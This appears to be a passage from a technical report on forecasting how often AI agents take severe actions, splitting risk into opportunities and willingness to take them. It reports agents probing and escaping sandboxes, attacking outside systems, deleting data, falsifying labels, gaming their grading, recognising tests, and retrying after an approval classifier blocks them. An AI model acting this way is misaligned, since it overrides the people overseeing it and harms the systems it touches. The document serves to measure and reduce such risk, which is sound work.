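When both rates fall, comparing the size of the falls helps to show whether seeking changed. Suppose that before training the agent finds the password in 40% of open-environment runs and deletes the tables in 20% of the runs where it has the password, however it got it. It then deletes the tables in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of open-environment runs. If training lowers the 20% to 5% and doesn't change seeking, the open-environment rate should fall to 2%. A fall to 0.5% would mean that the agent now finds the password in only 10% of open-environment runs.

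An agent may also find fewer chances after training because it has become worse at searching. Testers can check this by adding runs in which they tell the agent to look for the password. Suppose the agent finds it in 90% of those runs both before and after training, but its rate without the instruction falls from 40% to 10%. Its ability to find the password hasn't changed, so it has become less inclined to look.

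The instructions have to be identical before and after training, because a small change in wording can have a larger effect than the training. In a simulated hacking exercise that AISI ran for OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects or took similar actions in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The agent's name should stay the same too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

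Testers should include tasks the agent can finish honestly as well as impossible ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. A suite made up only of impossible tasks would therefore overstate how much an agent seeks opportunities in ordinary work.

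Open-environment tests also need more runs, because the agent reaches the opportunity in only some of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the supplied-chance test, a developer needs about 200 runs before training and 200 after. Detecting a fall from 8% to 4% in the open environment takes about 550 runs before and 550 after. At $1.50 a run, all 1,500 runs would cost $2,250.

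### The selection trap

When training changes which opportunities arise, p measured in deployment can move in the opposite direction to the risk. Suppose that before training an agent has 1,000 chances per million episodes and takes 10% of them. After training it has only 100, but these are the most tempting ones and it takes 30% of them. Severe actions then fall from 100 to 30 per million episodes, even though p has tripled.

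before: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 incidents per million episodes

after: 100 × 0.30 = 30 incidents per million episodes

Incidents have fallen by 70% while p has tripled, so p alone would make the agent look more dangerous after training. These figures don't show whether training changed the agent's willingness to take a chance. To find that out, we would need to know how often it took the 100 hard chances before training.

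| Hard chances taken before | Other 900 taken before | Hard chances taken after | Change in the agent's response to hard chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.9% | 30% | Takes them half again as often |
| 30% | 7.8% | 30% | None |
| 50% | 5.6% | 30% | Takes them 40% less often |

Every row gives 100 incidents before training and 30 after. The estimator can avoid the trap by giving both versions of the agent the same fixed set of opportunities, including ones like the 900 that no longer arise. If the trained agent still took 7.8% of those when testers supplied them, and 30% of the hard ones, its p on the fixed set would be 10%, the same as before training. All of the improvement would have come from fewer chances. The estimator can't learn this from deployment records, because after training they no longer contain the 900.

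The reverse can also happen, with p falling while the number of incidents stays the same. If a new version opens so many files that it comes across 10,000 chances per million episodes and takes 1% of them, p has fallen tenfold, but there are still 100 incidents. The extra chances would become dangerous if a later change made the agent more willing to take them.

### Comparing released models

Anthropic has published a test of whether eight of its models seek chances to take severe actions. In simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and server operations, the agent could finish its task only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent made a concrete attempt to cross that boundary. The table shows these rates next to the rates of severe action in the simulated hacking exercises from the previous section, where the agent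 could already reach the internet.

| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Took a severe action in the hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Only Mythos 5.1 gives a clear sign that seeking chances fell further than taking them. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, escape attempts disappeared, but severe actions fell only to 33%. For Opus 5, the comparison depends on the measure. Its rate of escape attempts was 75% lower than Mythos 5's and its rate of severe actions was 62% lower, but in percentage points the drop was larger for severe actions (51 points) than for escape attempts (44 points).

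Replays of the July incidents suggest the same about Mythos 5.1. The replays began just before another model's harmful actions, and Mythos 5.1 still took a harmful action on the next turn in roughly 15% to 25% of them, depending on the incident. These results fit an agent that has stopped seeking chances but still takes some it is given. The evidence is weak, though, because the sandbox jobs were ordinary technical work while the other tests involved hacking, and that difference could itself explain the gap in results.

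Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. With only eight models, the true relationship could still be fairly strong, but a developer shouldn't substitute one test for the other.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra suggests that Astra both seeks and takes chances less often. On tasks like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol speculated about finding and contacting other agents in 43% of a sample of runs, and Astra did so in under 4%. Astra arguably tried to contact them in 0.2%. In another test, OpenAI placed a message board where the agent would almost certainly find it and filled it with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% and followed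 the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

Other kinds of seeking may not have declined. In the coding replays described earlier, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. An estimator should count each kind of seeking separately, because a large fall in attempts to contact other agents doesn't help a company mainly worried about stolen passwords.

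Apollo Research gave the two models a chance to falsify data labels during a research task. Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, and Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour little evidence about the model's alignment.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training, because released models can also differ in size, skill, training data and ability to recognise a test. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that its models' escape rates differ mainly because of reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended).

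### Experiments that isolate training

To test the effect of reward hacking, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks whose grading the model could exploit. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. However, the training was designed to expose a danger, not to make the model safer.

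Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8, trained to exploit its grading, on the simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, with an error range of about 26% to 52%, while none of the eight production models attacked. That error range is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three.

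The 38% combines seeking with taking. The task had no honest solution, and the agent first had to break into an internal package manager to get the access it needed for the attack. Anthropic made the break-in easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. The overall rate would be 38% if 40% of runs gained access and 95% of those attacked, or if 95% gained access and 40% of those attacked. Reporting how many runs reached each stage would separate seeking from taking.

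Reward hacking doesn't always lead to attacks. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with exploitable grading. The models learned to exploit the grading and also did so on new kinds of task, but did not become egregiously misaligned. A developer who finds that a model cheats on its grading therefore has a reason to test it for opportunity-seeking, but can't assume the result.

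To test training meant to make a model safer, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it along two branches. One branch became the released model, and the other was trained on a wider range of what Anthropic calls alignment environments. In a typical environment, a legitimate barrier makes an ordinary task impossible, and Anthropic rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the barrier.

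Anthropic then scored both branches from 1 to 10, where lower is better, for biased reasoning such as explaining away evidence that a target was real. The average was about 5.2 at the point where the branches split, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the branch with more alignment environments. The released model's training had also begun to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions. If the other branch lacked that penalty, the penalty could explain part of the difference in scores.

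Rewarding a model for stopping at a barrier directly trains it not to look for chances, so it might reduce seeking more than taking. A score for biased reasoning can't confirm this, because an agent can explain away evidence both when it looks for a chance and when it takes one. Running the supplied-chance and open-environment tests on both branches would settle the question for this kind of training.

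Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on fictional dilemmas in which the agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Every dilemma included the chance to do harm, so the tests measured how often the agent took it.

| Added training | Amount of text, in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
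| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test greatly reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on giving advice did better in the audits, although its training was much less like the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on situations like the test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

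A similar mismatch would badly distort an estimate of p. Suppose training makes the agent in the running example 20 times less likely to delete data in the 10% of real opportunities that resemble the tests, and has no effect on the rest. Testers would estimate p at 0.125% and predict about 4 deletions a month. The true number would be about 68, almost all from the 2,700 opportunities that don't resemble the tests. Testers should therefore keep some kinds of supplied chance out of the training data and use only those to measure p.

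The format of the training may also matter. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, which Kutasov and colleagues think largely explains why those models misbehaved as agents. Adding tool descriptions to such chats, even for tools the model never needed, made its behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster. Agents usually seek opportunities by using tools, so chat-only training might leave seeking largely unchanged, but the study didn't test this.

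None of these experiments included both kinds of test before and after safety training, so a company can't use a published figure for how much training reduces seeking. If it has repeated only its supplied-chance tests since training, it should keep the old number of sought chances and show how much the estimate depends on it. For example, if training halves the agent's likelihood of taking either kind of chance, 2,500 supplied and 500 sought chances produce about 38 deletions a month. The total would be 31 if the number of sought chances had also halved, and 50 if it had doubled.

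## Forecasting how opportunities grow as agents are given more to do

A new model can be less willing to take severe actions than the old one and still take more of them, because people give it more work and wider permissions. If N is the number of episodes, the expected number of incidents is N × q × p. With a prime for each forecast value, the growth in incidents is

(N′/N) × (q′/q) × (p′/p)

Because the growth factors multiply, moderate increases in each combine into a large one. If episodes double and q triples, p must fall to a sixth of its old value to keep the number of incidents the same.

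Companies don't plan how many opportunities their agents will have, but they do plan longer tasks and new permissions. It therefore helps to split q into parts that follow from those plans:

q ≈ k × d × h

Here k is the average number of steps in an episode, d is the share of steps at which the agent holds the dangerous permission, and h is the chance that a risky situation arises at such a step. Suppose each step is one tool call and the agent in the running example makes 50 per episode. It has production access at 6% of steps, and an ambiguous clean-up arises at 1 in 10,000 of those steps.

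50 × 0.06 × 0.0001 = 0.0003

### When the approximation fails

The product k × d × h is really the average number of risky situations per episode. It is close to q only while few episodes contain more than one. If situations arise independently, an episode with m permitted steps has at least one with probability

1 − (1 − h)^m

For 50 permitted steps and an h of 1 in 10,000, this is almost exactly the 0.5% that multiplication gives. But suppose the risky situation is finding a stray password, and this happens at 1% of steps. Multiplication then gives 50% for 50 steps and an impossible 150% for 150 steps, while the true figures are 39% and 78%. Tripling the task's length therefore only doubles q in this case, although p will probably rise because each episode offers more chances.

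The approximation also assumes that the extra steps resemble the old ones. Tripling the steps adds no ambiguous clean-ups if every task includes one database update regardless of length, but it may more than triple them if errors build up over a long task.

A third mistake is to use the share of episodes for d instead of the share of steps. Suppose 6% of episodes have production access and run for 200 steps, while the others run for 40. The agent then has access at 24% of all steps, so setting d to 6% would make q a quarter of its correct value.

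### A ninefold rise

Suppose the company expects episodes to double, steps per episode to triple and the permitted share of steps to rise by half.

| Quantity | Now | Forecast | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes a month (N) | 10 million | 20 million | 2 |
| Steps per episode (k) | 50 | 150 | 3 |
| Share of steps with production access (d) | 6% | 9% | 1.5 |
| Chance of an ambiguous clean-up at such a step (h) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
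| Opportunities a month | 3,000 | 27,000 | 9 |
| Deletions a month if p stays at 2.5% | 75 | 675 | 9 |

To keep deletions at 75 a month, p would have to fall to 75/27,000, or 0.28%, a drop of about 89%. GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor in OpenAI's replays, and a drop of that size would still leave about 317 deletions a month. The company would also need more tests to confirm the improvement, since by the rule of three it takes about 1,080 tests without a deletion to show that p is below 0.28%.

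Growth can also bring out actions that the company has never seen. An action that occurs once in 100 million episodes now has about a 10% chance of occurring in a given month. If its opportunities also grow ninefold, that chance rises to 59%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's probability of drawing out a harmful behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their method helps with growth in N but not with new permissions.

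### How fast the parts are growing

The number of users is the easiest part to track. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of OpenAI's agent Codex increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) puts the total at over 5 million. The number of episodes may have grown faster than the number of users, because some people now run several agents at once. Each week, more than 10% of Codex users have three or more agents running at once at some point.

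The evidence on steps per episode is less direct. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Neither figure gives the average, which is needed to forecast k. If 999 of every 1,000 turns lasted 45 seconds and the other one grew from 25 minutes to 45, total working time would rise by less than 3%. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

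The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Opportunities can therefore increase without a new model, because users trust the existing one more.

Two other findings from the study are consistent with this. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The share of sessions with full automatic approval also rises with users' experience, from about 20% to over 40%. This compares newer users with more experienced ones, so it doesn't give a growth rate for the whole product. If an influx of newcomers cut experienced users' share of sessions from a half to a quarter, the overall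 rate would drop from about 30% to 25%, even if every user was becoming more permissive.

Newer data show people delegating larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These increases overstate how much the average task grew if people also sent more requests. For example, if 1% of requests are eight hours or more, a user who sends 2 requests a month has a 2% chance of sending at least one that long, and a user who sends 30 has a 26% chance.

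Typical use of agents could grow toward what heavy users do now. At OpenAI, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on one day in June 2026, but employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day across several agents.

Measures of what models can do are a poor substitute for counting steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Agents often finish such tasks faster and in fewer actions than people, so a doubled horizon doesn't mean twice as many steps. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its task set. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also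 becoming harder to measure.

In the forecast, the permitted share rises by half, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar rise in a related measure. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. These sessions are more likely than most to involve live systems, though the study doesn't report which permissions the agents held. Sessions typically had about four turns of around 10 actions each, or roughly 40 steps in all.

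### Automated approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps. Auto mode makes it easier to leave an agent running for hours, so it should raise k. It also changes the safeguard that acts after the agent has chosen a command, which neither q nor p covers.

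Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Longer episodes therefore create more opportunities and also weaken manual approval.

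The table applies these results to a company that relies on manual approval instead of the filter in the running example. The last column uses the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases.

| | Deleting commands a month | Get past manual approval | Get past auto mode (11% missed) | Get past auto mode (17% missed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 75 | 65 | 8 | 13 |
| After ninefold growth | 675 | 583 | 74 | 115 |

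If the company switches to auto mode while its opportunities grow ninefold, its losses rise from 65 a month to between 74 and 115. The better safeguard offsets most of the growth in opportunities, but the company would need another improvement of the same size to offset as much of the next ninefold rise.

The experiment probably understates how well manual approval works for important tasks, because the testers were not protecting their own projects. In Anthropic's flagged sessions, described earlier, auto mode had the lower rate of serious harm, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour, so neither rate applies to real traffic. Anthropic still recommends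 that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A blocked agent can also try again. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If the classifier missed 11% of attempts independently, there would be a 30% chance that at least one of three attempts got through. The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that has blocked one command is likely to block a similar one.

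### What breaks an extrapolation

New tools can create kinds of opportunity that don't appear in old logs, and a forecast that multiplies past counts by a growth factor will put these at zero. For example, a company whose logs predate its payment tool can't use them to forecast unauthorised payments. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the agent, such as by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of public tool packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads don't show how often agents used the tools.

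The company should give such a tool its own branch. Suppose 200,000 episodes a month will include the payment tool, one in 1,000 of them will offer a chance to make an unauthorised payment, and the agent will take 2% of those chances. That comes to 4 unauthorised payments a month. If the guessed rate of one in 1,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the range is 0.4 to 40.

Users' habits change too, sometimes in ways that can't continue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, a pace at which every user would have had such a rule within a year. Two months later auto mode became the default, and it ignores the broadest rules while it is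 on. The developer made this change partly in response to the June trend, so a forecast that continued the trend would have missed it.

The value of p may change in the same release that widens permissions. If a company introduces a new model and production access together, it can't tell from its incident count which of them caused a rise. It can find out by testing both models under both the old and the new permissions. An unchanged model's p can also change if the mix of situations changes. In the earlier suite of 600 tests, the agent deleted data in 60% of blocked clean-ups, where every safe way of finishing had failed. If longer tasks raised the share of blocked clean-ups from 1% to 3% of opportunities, p would rise from 2.4% to 3.6%.

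### Lowering q by limiting permissions

A company can prevent this growth by limiting the access it gives agents. Stix and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, which is to give a system only the permissions its task requires. Suppose that in 9% of the forecast's episodes, the agent has the production password for all 150 steps but needs it for only 10. If the company issues the password for those 10 steps alone, the share of all steps at which an agent has it falls from 9% to 0.6%, and opportunities fall from 27,000 a month to 1,800, which is fewer than before the growth.

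That estimate is optimistic if the risky situations arise mostly at the steps that need access. Ambiguous clean-ups follow database updates, and the agent can't update a database without the password. If half of the risky situations arise during those 10 steps, 13,500 opportunities remain. The company could reduce that number further by using a password that allows updates but not deletions, or by making deleted tables recoverable for a month.

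Unlike safety training or a classifier, removing a permission works whatever the model's p is. As Stein points out, the tendency to misbehave comes from the model, but it can do harm only if the tools allow it. The company also doesn't have to retest the restriction for each new model, unless that model is better at getting round it.

Restricting agents has drawbacks, however. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any need for network access breaks the isolation. Agents in Anthropic's sandbox tests also often tried to break out when they had no permitted way to finish, so withholding a password may remove one opportunity but lead the agent to look for another. People work around restrictions too. One company adopted auto mode because repeated approval requests were leading its engineers to turn off the checks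 altogether.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen agents' permissions over time. A forecast should therefore lower q to account for a limit on permissions only if the company has already put the limit in place or committed to a date for it. The forecast should also show the result without the limit.

### Making and recording the forecast

The company can first forecast each part from the most informative source, using sales plans for episodes, trial runs for steps, permission settings for the permitted share, and logs for risky situations. It then gives each part a range and combines the ranges on the log scale, as before. The ranges below are invented.

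| Part | Growth factor | 95% factor each way |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2 | 1.3 |
| Steps per episode | 3 | 1.8 |
| Permitted share of steps | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Risky situations per permitted step | 1 | 2 |
| All opportunities | 9 | 2.7 |

Opportunities should grow by a factor of 3.3 to 25, so p would have to fall by 70% to 96% to keep deletions level. The forecast of 675 deletions a month is less certain than the growth factor because it also depends on today's estimate, which has its own errors. Including the earlier uncertainty factors of 2.8 for sampling and 4 for unrealistic tests gives a range of about 90 to 5,000 deletions a month.

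Growth is often easier to estimate than the level it starts from. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas one plausible systematic error changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Similarly, a company can be fairly sure that its agents' opportunities for severe actions will multiply but unsure how many they have now.

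The company can try the new permissions on a small scale before the full release. In 40,000 episodes it should find about 54 opportunities, with a forecast range of roughly 20 to 140. A count of 54 would narrow the uncertainty in the new q to a factor of about 1.3 each way. The agent would probably make about one deletion during the trial, so staff should check every deletion command before it runs.

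The company should write down its forecast, with ranges and a date, before it sees any results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows why. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about 5, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but having a written forecast let her notice the problem ten months before the year ended. If the company records each part of its forecast separately, it can also see which part was wrong.

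The record should list the changes that require a new estimate before they take effect:

| Change | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| A tool that can delete, pay, publish or send | A new branch with its own q and p |
| A broader password, or access at more steps | The permitted share and the risky situations per step |
| A different way of approving actions | Steps per episode and the share of severe actions that the safeguard misses |
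| A new model | p, and how often the agent seeks its own chances |
| A way for agents to exchange messages | The chance of a shared incident in each launch |
| Tasks longer than almost any in the logs | Risky situations per step, and p late in an episode |

Users can widen permissions without telling the company, so the company should also check the permitted share in its logs every month and make a new estimate if the share falls outside the forecast range.
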